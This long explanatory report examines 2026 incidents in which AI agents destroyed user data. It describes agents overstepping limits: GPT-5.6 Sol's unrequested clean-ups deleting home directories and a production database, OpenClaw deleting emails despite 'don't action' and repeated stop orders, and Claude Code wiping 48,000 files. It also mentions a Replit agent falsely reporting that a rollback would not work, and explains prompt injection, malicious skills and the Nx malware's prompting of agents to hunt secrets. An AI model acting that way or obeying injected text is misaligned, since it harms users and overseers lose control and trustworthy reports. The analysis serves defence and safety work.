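### The destructive-actions test

GPT-5.6 Sol looked about as careful as its predecessor in another of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI planted a user's changes and data in the agent's workspace, gave the agent a difficult task, and checked whether it overwrote them. The table also includes Terra and Luna, the two cheaper models in the GPT-5.6 family.

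| Model | Left the user's data alone | Left the data alone and did the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73% | 32% |

OpenAI describes Sol's score in the first column as "slightly below" GPT-5.5's, but Sol's failure rate was about 40% higher. It overwrote something in 17% of runs, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI does not state how many runs it made. With a hundred for each model, a five-point gap could easily be chance.

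The equal scores in the second column don't show this gap. Both models did the task without damage in 44 runs out of a hundred. Of the other 56, GPT-5.5 damaged the user's data in 12 and Sol in 17.

OpenAI designed the test to provoke the mistake, and most real sessions contain no such trap. The test is useful for comparing models, but Sol's failure rate of one in six doesn't measure how often it damages data in ordinary sessions.

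A model's score on this test can stay steady even if the model does more damage at work, because the test looks for only one kind of failure. It checks planted files in a workspace, so it won't detect an agent that cleans up the wrong virtual machine, copies somebody's credentials, or deletes a folder elsewhere on the disk. The replayed sessions also came from long jobs at high reasoning settings, where OpenAI found the model most inclined to keep going.

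OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions not to overwrite users' work. For GPT-5.6, it relied instead on training the model to be careful, aiming to let it work more independently.

### Three losses in July 2026

On Friday 10 July, Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, was using Codex in Ultra mode, which gives the agent a high degree of autonomy. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a sub-agent (an agent that the main one starts to do part of a job) got the location of a folder wrong during a clean-up. It ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`, which deletes Shumer's home directory. He stopped the command after most of his files had been deleted.

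Ticong (2026) reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* that Shumer acknowledged he had been using full-access mode. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later contacted him and offered help.

Three days after Shumer's post, the Brazilian developer Bruno Lemos wrote that Sol had deleted his entire production database. *Directory Change Triggered Failure*, an article by the German technology outlet it-daily, reports that he was also using full-access mode. Lemos said no other model had done this to him, and his screenshot showed the agent's explanation that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests".

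Integration tests check that the parts of a program work together, including its database. Many begin by emptying the database so that every run starts from the same state. This is harmless on a test copy, but the tests use whichever database the project's settings specify. If that is the live database, an ordinary test command deletes the customers' records.

Joey Kudish, the third developer, said Sol finished his task correctly and then began a clean-up he had not requested. Sol passed a wrong or incomplete folder location to a sub-agent, which started deleting files from his home directory. Kudish recovered from backups but thought the model needed to be "toned down".

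In Kudish's account, the model was overeager in starting a clean-up, and it then accidentally ran the clean-up in the wrong location. Training a model to stay within its instructions could have prevented the first mistake, but it would not prevent a slip during a clean-up the user had asked for, which is how reports describe Shumer's case.

### How a clean-up can delete the home directory

An environment variable is a named value that the operating system passes to each program it starts. The variable HOME holds the location of the user's home directory, such as `/Users/anna` on a Mac, and programs use it to find settings and saved logins. When a command contains `$HOME`, the shell replaces it with that location before running the command.

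Developers sometimes point HOME at an empty temporary folder on purpose. A program they are testing then can't read their personal settings, and any files it creates end up somewhere disposable. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained on 16 July that the model had tried to use HOME for a temporary folder and had then deleted the real home directory, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. An invented example shows how this can happen:

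1. The agent creates a temporary folder, `/tmp/scratch`.
2. It sets HOME to `/tmp/scratch` and runs a program, which saves its settings there.
3. To clean up, the agent runs `rm -rf "$HOME"`, on the assumption that the shell will fill in `/tmp/scratch`.
4. HOME has its usual value again by this time, so the shell fills in `/Users/anna`, and `rm` deletes Anna's files.

HOME can return to its usual value because a change to an environment variable lasts only as long as the shell in which the agent made it. If the harness starts a new shell for each command, the change is lost before the next command runs. A sub-agent that cleans up in its own shell may never have had the temporary value.

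The mistake can occur in a single line. In `HOME=/tmp/scratch rm -rf $HOME`, the shell fills in `$HOME` before the new value takes effect, so the command deletes the real home directory. Sottiaux did not say which version of the mistake the model made.

Some reports muddled this explanation. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* says the model accidentally cleared the HOME variable, but the files were lost because the model deleted the folder that the variable named. Clearing the variable alone would have disrupted some programs but left every file in place.

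OpenAI had already warned in its safety documentation for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that a simple instruction such as "clean the folder" can mask a dangerous command like `rm -rf`. Docker describes an earlier case in which Claude, another company's model, ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items were project folders, but the last, `~/`, is the home directory. The developer lost years of work and family photographs, along with the Mac's store of saved passwords, which left Claude Code unable to log in.

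Monitoring the model's reasoning might not catch a mistake like this. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol describes its planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5, which makes destructive behaviour easier to detect. But if the model mistakes the home directory for a temporary folder, its reasoning would presumably describe deleting a temporary folder. Checking the actual location just before the deletion doesn't rely on that description.

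### OpenAI's explanation and the August fix

Sottiaux said OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and that the deletions happened "most commonly" when users had turned on full access and were running Codex without its sandbox or automatic review. He added that OpenAI did not want the system to behave this way even in that mode, and that such incidents happened "extremely rarely", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*.

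Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, goes further and states that none of the reported deletions happened while Codex's sandbox or approval prompts were active. Three public reports are weak evidence for this. If half of all users ran Codex with full access, all three cases would come from that half by chance one time in eight.

A better reason to accept the conclusion is that the sandbox normally blocks changes outside the project and temporary folders, so it would have protected the rest of the home directory.

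OpenAI's explanation fits Shumer's loss well and may fit Kudish's. It doesn't fit Lemos's, because tests that empty a database don't involve the HOME variable. The default sandbox, which has no network access, would probably have protected a database on another server, but not if the developer had allowed network access so that the agent could run such tests.

Sottiaux promised a detailed post-mortem within days, and published a follow-up in August. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* summarises three measures from it:

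- OpenAI instructed Codex not to reuse system variables such as HOME.
- It strengthened the automatic checks on high-risk deletion commands.
- It added safety training to discourage destructive behaviour.

Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), relaying The Decoder, adds that Codex now checks the target of a deletion command before running it. OpenAI also removed a way for users to turn on full access by accident. Any users who lost files after turning it on that way had not knowingly accepted the risk. Neither summary gives the number of users who lost data.

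Checking the target is probably the most dependable of these measures for home directories, because it works even when the model is wrong about its location. The instruction not to reuse HOME is weaker, since a model can fail to follow it or make a similar mistake with another variable. It also partly reverses OpenAI's decision to rely less on cautious instructions. None of the measures would obviously stop a test command from emptying a live database, unless the new training covers that case.

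Users continued to report other kinds of damage. In the GitHub post *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger complained that Codex with a later model, GPT-6 Sol, had wrecked a server it was only supposed to restart, and put the cost at more than $10,000. systemd starts and manages services on most Linux machines, so losing it can leave a server unable to run properly. The account is unconfirmed, but checking what an agent is about to delete would not prevent every way it could break a server.

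### The 48,000 files that Claude Code deleted

Anthropic's models made similar mistakes that summer. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it, according to *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* in Tom's Hardware. Another developer lost a 700 GB home directory while testing safeguards against deletion, according to the same publication's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. The cause was a variable collision, in which two parts of a program use the same name for different things.

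A case from September involved links instead of variables. On Windows, a junction is a link that makes the files in one folder appear to be stored in another. Junctions save space by letting a test environment use a large set of files without copying them. To remove a junction safely, a program must delete only the link. If the program treats the junction as an ordinary folder, it will delete the real files in the folder the link points to.

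The developer was repairing software that analyses historical prices of stock options. In *'I broke something'*, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, drawing on Fadilpašić (2026), reports that he told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the live files unchanged. The first 10 of the 11 repair tasks went well. The last was to rebuild a test environment that contained 614 junctions pointing to the live files.

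During the clean-up, Claude Code followed the junctions and deleted about 55,550 files. Roughly 7,300 were meant to be removed, but the other 48,218 belonged to the live project. The deletion took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. That is more than 500 files a second, too fast for anyone to read the names or stop the script in time to save most of the files.

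The agent then told the developer, "I broke something." This admission was more useful than the Replit agent's false claim that a rollback would not work, but it came too late to save the files.

The script also damaged the project's Git repository, destroying the stored file contents and history but leaving the index, which lists the tracked files. Git could still show thousands of file names but could not restore the files. Commits protect against a bad edit, but not against losing the folder that holds them. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, Reddit users criticised the developer for having no copy on a remote service such as GitHub.

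All these reports go back to one Reddit post, which has since disappeared, so the developer is the only source for the details. The mistake is plausible, because clean-up scripts written by people have long had the same bug in how they handle links.

In this case Claude Code had written the faulty script itself, according to Developpez.com's *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*. A permission prompt could have given only limited protection, because a prompt to run a clean-up script may show only the script's name, and even someone who read the code would have had to notice that it did not handle junctions. A script can also bypass Claude Code's built-in check on `rm` and `rmdir` by deleting files in another way.

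Both this deletion and the one on Shumer's Mac began when an agent tried to remove something temporary, but the name it used led to the user's real files. A sandbox would have blocked the deletion on the Mac because the home directory was outside the project. It would have helped in the September case only if the live files were outside the folders that Claude Code could change.

### What a rare failure adds up to

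Ammon News' *OpenAI gives warning about potentially disastrous ChatGPT behaviour* (2026) quotes Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of current AI, calling the July deletions "a clear reminder that current AI cannot be trusted". OpenAI responded that the deletions were extremely rare. Both can be right, because people run these agents so often that even a rare failure can affect some users.

If each session has a probability p of serious damage, and the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one such loss in n sessions is

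1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose one session in 10,000 does serious damage. A developer who runs 20 sessions a day will run 5,000 in a 250-day working year. The chance that none of them does serious damage is 0.9999 to the power 5,000, or about 61%. The developer therefore has about a 39% chance of serious damage at least once that year, even though 99.99% of sessions do none.

| Sessions with serious damage | Chance of a loss in 500 sessions | In 5,000 sessions | In 50,000 sessions |
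|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 99.3% | almost certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

For one developer to keep the yearly risk down to 1%, the rate would have to be about one in 500,000.

Nobody outside OpenAI can work out the true rate of file loss with GPT-5.6 Sol. Sottiaux's "handful" covers only the reports that OpenAI investigated, and some users who lose files never report it. The number of full-access sessions is also unknown to outsiders. Five losses would be a rate of one in 10,000 if there were 50,000 sessions, but one in a million if there were five million.

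Rates this low are hard to measure before a release. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes about 300 runs without a failure, and ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If a new model's failure rate were two in 10,000 instead of the old model's one in 10,000, a test would need about 235,000 sessions with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Replaying old sessions, as OpenAI did, is one of the few practical ways to get that many.

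The 39% figure also assumes that every session carries the same risk, which is unlikely. A mistake with HOME can happen only when the agent tries to reuse that variable, and some developers' projects call for this much more often than others. In an extreme case, 1% of users might face a risk of one in 100 per session and everyone else none. The average risk would still be one in 10,000, but over 5,000 sessions each, nearly all of that 1% would lose data and nobody else would. A randomly chosen user's chance of a loss would then be about 1%, not 39%.

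Real risks probably fall between these two cases, so a developer can't infer their own risk from an average. A year without trouble is some evidence that a developer is in the safer group, but only while the work stays the same. The September developer's first ten tasks went well, but only the eleventh involved rebuilding the test environment.

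## Computer-use agents and OpenClaw

A computer-use agent operates ordinary programs by reading the screen, clicking and typing. It can work with software that has no command-line version, such as an insurer's claims form, and it can do damage there without running a shell command. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that spread quickly in early 2026, can control a browser this way. It also has access to a shell, saved logins and a link to the chat apps on its owner's phone.

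### How an agent uses a screen

A computer-use agent runs the same loop as a coding agent, except that the model receives pictures instead of text output. For example, a user might ask for last month's phone bill.

1. The harness takes a screenshot of the browser and sends it to the model with the request.
2. The model finds the "Bills" link in the picture and asks for a click at that point, say 412 pixels from the left edge and 230 from the top.
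3. The harness clicks there, waits a few seconds and takes a new screenshot.
4. The model checks the new picture and asks for the next click or keystroke. This continues until the bill is on the disk.

The model works only from screenshots, so it can miss changes that happen before its click arrives. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduces a test of long computer tasks, describes a hotel booking page with a pop-up that keeps moving. The agent correctly located the close button in the screenshot, but the button had moved by the time it clicked. On a real website, a late click could hit something else.

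Some agents send several actions between screenshots. This cut Claude Opus 4.8's average from about 190 rounds per task to 103 and slightly raised its score, but the later actions in each batch rely on a screenshot taken before the earlier ones ran.

### Why a click is harder to limit than a command

The text of a shell command gives at least a rough idea of what it will do, and a harness can enforce an allow rule by matching the words. A click is only a pair of coordinates, and the same spot may hold "Archive" on one page and "Delete forever" on the next, so the harness has to interpret the page before it can apply a rule. In a browser, it can often look up the button's label, but a label like "Continue" doesn't show whether the click will open another form or place an order.

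Logins are a bigger problem. After a user logs in to a website, the browser stores a cookie that identifies the session, and the site treats every request from that session as the user's own, including those an agent makes. An everyday browser may be logged in to email, a bank, an employer's systems and several shops at once. Access to the email account can also give access to other accounts, since many sites send password-reset links there.

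A program that connects to Gmail through Google's API can have a token that only allows reading, but anyone who controls a logged-in browser can also send and delete emails. Anthropic gives instructions for clearing out promotional emails with Claude in Chrome, its browser extension. The extension has full access to the mailbox because it works inside the user's Gmail session, but it acts only after the user confirms. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* reports that Claude can now also send emails without approval if the user allows it.

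Users can reduce the risk by giving the agent a separate browser that is logged in only to the sites it needs. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, ran in a browser on OpenAI's servers and started with none of the user's logins. Restricting logins limits both the damage an agent can do and the tasks it can complete.

### OSWorld scores and the human baseline

The usual test of these agents is *OSWorld*, which gives them everyday tasks in real programs and checks the result automatically. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that OSWorld has 369 tasks. When the test came out in 2024, the best agent completed about 12% of the tasks and people completed about 72%.

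| Date | Agent | OSWorld score |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | 38.1% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |
| August 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% |

The Sonnet 4.5 figures come from gentic.news, the figures for the 2024 model and Sonnet 4.6 from GReverse's *How Claude's Computer Use Accuracy Soared from 15% to 72.5%* (2026), and the August 2026 figures from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). OSWorld-Verified is a corrected version of the test, so the earliest scores are not strictly comparable with the later ones.

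In 2025, these products scored well below humans. Operator failed about three in five tasks. In July, OpenAI introduced Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, which combined the remote browser with a shell and research tools. Users of any of these products still had to expect frequent failures on tasks that take a person a couple of minutes.

The human score is an easy standard for the 2026 agents to meet. The testers were computer science students who had not used the programs before, so an agent that scores 86% may still be less capable than someone who uses a spreadsheet every day. The tasks are also short. A typical one is to fill the background of an image with green, and Epoch AI found that only about 12% need more than 20 steps and 5% more than 50.

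### Longer tasks and partial credit

XLANG Lab's newer test, OSWorld 2.0, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim, which involves reading the company's rules, finding receipts in an inbox, checking them against bank charges and recovering an employee number from an old report. A new email may change the claim halfway through, and the agent is supposed to ask the user about evidence that doesn't match.

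Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the older test but completed only 20.6% of these tasks, at about $72 each. Its partial-credit score was 54.8%. XLANG Lab attributes most of the failures to losing track of instructions, missing messages and not checking results, rather than to trouble with clicking. None of the models the lab compared by task length completed a task that would take a person more than 163 minutes.

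Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent has to pass all of them to complete a task. If the checkpoints carried equal weight, an expense claim with one missing receipt would earn about 96% in partial credit but count as a failure under the strict measure. The strict measure is the better guide if the employer would send the claim back, though partial credit may be more informative for a draft that the user plans to edit.

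The tracking site Steel.dev lists both scores for several later agents:

| Agent | Partial credit | Completed in full | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | XLANG Lab |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic |

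The rows come from different versions of the test, and Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for its run, so small differences mean little. Still, Simular's agent earned more partial credit than Opus 5 but completed fewer tasks, so both measures are useful.

The newest published scores measure only partial credit, not how many tasks the agents finished. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores on the offline part of a revised test, OSWorld 2.1, of 89.3% for Fable 5.2, 87.2% for Opus 5.5, 81.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. These are much higher than the scores from June, but they are hard to compare with scores from OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% for that model on the earlier version, about seven points lower, at roughly 40 minutes per task.

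The scores also reflect little of what else an agent did during a task. XLANG Lab checked some tasks for harmful side effects and found that one agent had successfully uploaded a code project but published a secret key with it. Another agent saw that the disk had 398 MB left and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, which filled the disk.

In 216 runs, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks and extracted hidden data from applications in about 14%. Some of this is harmless, since editing a file directly can be quicker than clicking through menus, but it also skips the warnings the menus would have shown. When an unexpected prompt appeared, one agent repeatedly killed the office program LibreOffice and ignored the options to recover documents.

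METR's finding that longer tasks are harder for agents applies only partly here. Of the tasks that people could do in under 30 minutes, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. A short task can still require good timing, as the moving pop-up did, or a careful look at an edited video.

### Asking before a risky step

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested whether its models ask the user to confirm risky steps during computer use. It trains them to follow both its own policy for high-risk actions and a confirmation policy that developers can adapt to their products. OpenAI puts the policy in the model's standing instructions, so it can tighten the rules quickly without training a new model.

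Such a test measures whether the model asks when the policy requires it. In actual use, the model first has to recognise that a step is risky. If it mistakes an order button for a link to the next page, it has no reason to ask. A harness that stopped every payment for approval would depend less on the model's judgement, but it would need to detect payments reliably on thousands of differently designed websites.

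Agents also need to ask when they lack information. Six tasks in XLANG Lab's test depend on this, and Opus 4.7 earned 52% of the available credit on them, compared with 43% for GPT-5.5. Six tasks are too few to rank the models, but some of the failures would matter at work. For example, weaker agents submitted an incomplete visa application instead of asking for the missing financial documents.

### What OpenClaw can reach

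OpenClaw's appeal is that it can use nearly everything its owner can. The developer Peter Steinberger created it, and it was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot. *ClawdPwned*, a study of its add-ons, reports that more than 141,000 users had starred the project on GitHub and that people were connecting it to Slack, financial accounts and social media.

Users install OpenClaw on their own computers, often small ones that stay on all day, and send it requests through WhatsApp, Telegram or another chat app. A central program called the gateway passes these requests to a language model and carries out the model's tool calls. According to OpenClaw, the agent can run any shell command, read and write files, use the network and, if it has access to WhatsApp, send messages to anyone. It can also schedule jobs that keep running after the conversation ends.

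By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the owner's machine without permission prompts and with its sandbox off. It therefore has unrestricted access from the first start, whereas Claude Code users have to choose this. OpenClaw's developers call the lack of prompts "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". They designed the product for one trusted user, who presumably wants the assistant to keep working on errands when the user is away from the keyboard.

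OpenClaw is much stricter about who may give the agent orders. It ignores messages from an unknown sender until the owner approves a pairing code, and the gateway accepts only connections from the same machine unless the owner changes that. These are sensible defaults against strangers, but they don't help when the owner's request goes wrong or when an approved sender forwards a document that contains a prompt injection. If a team shares one agent, every member who can message it can use all of its permissions.

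OpenClaw publishes a safer configuration that blocks shell commands and file tools, and recommends that owners turn tools back on one at a time. It also prevents the agent from relaxing its approval settings through the gateway's configuration tool. However, an agent with an unrestricted shell could presumably edit the settings file directly. OpenClaw warns that no "perfectly secure" setup exists.

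### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, OpenClaw deleted part of the inbox of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She had asked it to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and had added, "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes the screenshot she posted.

The screenshot shows the agent running commands to search Gmail and clear out old messages. A comment in one command described a "nuclear option" that would trash everything older than 15 February except emails on a list to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, the last time in capitals, but the commands continued. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*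 reports that she killed the processes there.

TechBriefly (2026) reports the loss of more than 200 emails. The loss may not have been permanent, since Gmail normally keeps messages in the trash for 30 days.

Yue blamed compaction, the summarising of long sessions. The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary left out the instruction to wait.

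The size of the inbox matters, as a hypothetical example shows. If a model can take in 200,000 tokens and each email uses 500, the conversation fills up after about 400 emails. An inbox of 50 emails would never reach that limit, so testing on it would not reveal the problem, however many trials succeeded. With the real inbox, the summary might record that the user wanted old emails cleared out and list those the agent had already sorted. If it left out the instruction to wait, the model would read it as a request to delete the emails.

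Yue is the only source for this cause, and nobody has published the full log, but the explanation fits what is known about long tasks. XLANG Lab found that agents forgot details from early in a task when they had stored those details only in a compressed form of their earlier reasoning. In the expense claim, for example, the agent lost exact amounts and attachments before submitting it.

Compaction does not explain why the agent ignored the later messages, which were new and could not yet have been lost. OpenClaw may have held them back until the agent finished its current run of commands, as some harnesses do, in which case the model would not have seen "stop" while it was deleting. Or the model may have read the messages and carried on. Either way, a stop button that halts the program itself is more dependable than a message to the model.

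3DTested reports that the agent afterwards edited its MEMORY.md file, where OpenClaw keeps long-term notes that survive compaction. A rule saved there would probably have prevented this particular failure, but it would still have been an instruction that the model could misread or override, like the code freeze at Replit.

Yue's rule could have been enforced through access permissions, because the agent was using a command-line tool for Gmail rather than a browser. With a read-only token, it could still have drawn up its list of suggestions, but Google would have refused every attempt to delete. After reading the list, Yue would have had to grant wider access or delete the emails herself.

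### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Owners can extend OpenClaw with skills, which are folders containing instructions in a file called SKILL.md and sometimes scripts. When a task calls for a skill, the model reads the instructions and uses its normal tools to follow them. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that scripts in a skill run with the agent's permissions. Unit 42, the security research team at Palo Alto Networks, says a malicious skill can also act through accounts where the agent is already logged in.

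Most people get skills from ClawHub, a public registry. In early February 2026, the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on it and found that 341, or about 12%, were malicious. The researcher Oren Yomtov did the audit with his own OpenClaw agent and checked every finding himself. By 16 February, the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones, or about 8%.

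Other counts differ. Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42, and the Chinese security company Antiy counted 1,184 malicious skills, according to SC Media. The researchers looked at different sets of skills at different times. All of them counted skills rather than victims, and many of the skills were near-copies under slightly different names, so the share of downloads that were malicious could be much lower or higher than 12%.

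Of the first 341 skills, 335 belonged to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. They were disguised as tools for tracking cryptocurrency, summarising YouTube videos or updating the agent, and their documentation listed a "prerequisite" to install first. On a Mac, installing it meant pasting a command into the terminal that downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that steals saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and keys for remote servers. On Windows, the prerequisite was a download in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners cannot open.

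In this campaign, users usually ran the dangerous command themselves in their own terminal, so a sandbox around the agent would not have helped. Some of the remaining six skills worked differently. Two provided a working search of a prediction market, but a line hidden among hundreds of others gave the attacker a shell on the machine whenever someone used the search. Another, disguised as a weather tool, read the file containing OpenClaw's own credentials and sent it to an outside address. A sandbox without access to that file would have stopped the theft.

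Koi reported the skills to ClawHub for removal. According to OpenClaw Launchpad's *ClawHub Malicious Skills Report*, the maintainers then added scanning by VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, and Steinberger added a way for users to report a skill. OpenClaw also has a scanner that searches code line by line for dangerous patterns, such as starting another program. A critical finding blocks the installation of a plugin or of software that a skill depends on, while less serious findings only produce a warning.

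These checks should catch known malware and crude backdoors. They are less suited to catching a skill whose only harmful part is an English sentence asking the user to install something from another website. A scanner can flag such sentences, but many legitimate skills also need extra software, so it would either raise many false alarms or let some malicious skills through.

The maintainers did not change the permissions that make a bad skill damaging. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, in September 2026 the product still ran commands on the owner's machine without prompts and left the sandbox off. With the default Docker settings, the sandbox has no network access, so turning it on would also have prevented the weather skill from sending anything out.

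## Attacks that turn an agent's access against its user

An attacker can deliberately cause the same kind of damage as the accidents at Replit and PocketOS by getting an agent to run a destructive command. In July 2025, an outsider slipped a destructive instruction into a released version of Amazon's coding assistant. The next month, malware hidden in a popular programming tool started the coding agents on victims' machines and prompted them to look for secrets.

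Newer models resist hostile instructions much better than 2025 models did, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on who ran the test and what the agent was doing.

### How a document can give an agent orders

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a restaurant's reviews. One reviewer praises the soup, then asks any AI reading the page to finish with a poem about cheese. If the agent adds the poem, the reviewer has carried out a prompt injection. The reviewer only had to post text that the agent would read, and could do so without access to the user's computer or conversation.

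The model can make this mistake because the user's request, the harness's standing instructions, the contents of files and the output of commands all reach it as one sequence of text. Jha and colleagues point out that nothing enforces a separation between instructions and data. Harnesses label text as coming from the user or from a tool, and developers train models to give the user's words priority, but the model can still misinterpret those labels.

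The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, but language models have no equivalent defence.

An agent can't ignore every instruction it finds in a file, because a project's documentation contains many legitimate ones, such as which packages to install. Jha and colleagues conclude that defences which ask a model to tell legitimate instructions from malicious ones can work only some of the time. An attacker can also split a harmful request into normal-looking pieces across several files, for the agent to combine during a long task.

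Some attacks contain no instructions. An attacker can plant a plausible but insecure code example in documentation that the agent consults, and the agent may copy the flaw throughout a project. A filter that scans for suspicious instructions will not detect the example, and the resulting flaw looks like an ordinary bug.

### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison (2025), in *Living dangerously with Claude*, describes three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent, and calls the combination the "lethal trifecta":

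- The agent has access to private data.
- The agent reads content from sources the user can't trust.
- The agent can send data to the outside world.

An agent that meets only two of these conditions is much safer from theft. For example, if an agent can read private code and strangers' bug reports but can't send anything out, a hidden instruction can't get the code to the attacker.

Unrestricted access usually meets all three conditions. The agent can read the user's files and saved credentials. It also reads text written by outsiders during ordinary work, since fixing a bug may involve a web search, a stranger's bug report or a package's documentation. With a shell and a network connection, it can send a file to almost any server. This combination arises in normal use unless the user deliberately prevents it, such as by moving the credentials elsewhere or limiting the network.

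Willison's rule is to assume that anyone who can get text into the model's input fully controls the agent's tools. Most injection attempts against recent models fail, so the rule is too pessimistic as a prediction, but it is a reasonable way to decide what an agent should be able to access, since one successful attempt may be enough to cause harm.

The three conditions apply to theft. Destroying data requires fewer, because an agent that reads a hostile file and can delete the user's folders can do the damage without sending anything out. A backup can undo a deletion, but the owner of a stolen password has to cancel it before somebody uses it.

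### The Nx compromise of August 2025

Nx is a tool for building and testing large software projects, with about six million installs a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of it on npm, the public registry where most JavaScript developers get packages. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* presents the account of the attack from the company that makes Nx.

The attackers first exploited a flaw in the project's automated checks on GitHub, which ran text supplied by an outsider as if it were a command. No language model was involved at this stage, but the mistake was similar to the one behind prompt injection. The attackers used the flaw to steal Nx's npm publishing token. The versions they published stayed available for four hours.

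Installing one of them ran a script that collected credentials and uploaded them to a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account. The script also checked whether the machine had the command-line agents Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q, started any it found with permission prompts turned off, and asked for a list of files likely to be of interest.

The malware prompted the agent directly, so this was not prompt injection in the strict sense. A developer's own permission settings offered little protection because the malware chose the agent's permission mode. Someone who approved every command in their own sessions could still have had an agent working for the attackers in the background.

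The malware already had the victim's rights, so the agent gave it no new access, but it could make the search more flexible. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, suggests that using AI might also have helped the malware escape detection, while giving it more ways to fail.

It did fail, most of the time. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked credentials, found that only 95 of 366 targeted systems produced the requested list of files, or about 26%. It credits the agents, many of which refused to help. Wiz also puts the success rate at under a quarter but found several causes:

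- Some agents were not working, for example because the user's account had run out of credit or because nobody had yet accepted Claude Code's bypass mode on that machine.
- Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests it received. Gemini refused less often.
- Gemini CLI's default limit to the project folder stopped almost a quarter of its searches.
- In many other cases the agent searched only Nx's own folder and came back with 14 or 15 harmless files.

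The second of these depended on the model's judgement and the third on a fixed limit in the program, and both stopped similar shares of the requests. The attackers also changed their wording between versions. They were apparently experimenting, since one change made refusals more common.

The malware's ordinary code did far more damage than the agents. GitGuardian counted 2,349 distinct secrets from 1,079 systems, about half still valid when it checked. Wiz reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets leaked. In Wiz's sample, the AI search contributed more than 20,000 files, but they held fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets.

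Two days after the first leak, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted more than 6,700 repositories from at least 480 accounts, and GitGuardian counted 10,767. GitHub had quickly taken down the first batch of leaked credentials, but almost 90% of the GitHub tokens in that batch still worked more than a day later. Most of the victims Wiz contacted had not known they were affected.

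The Nx case is therefore better evidence of how much a developer's machine exposes than of how dangerous the agents of 2025 were. A more capable agent would search better, though it might also refuse more often.

### The Amazon Q extension of July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that runs inside the code editor VS Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that a GitHub token in the extension's build system had broader permissions than it should have. An outsider used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. The code contained an instruction for the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

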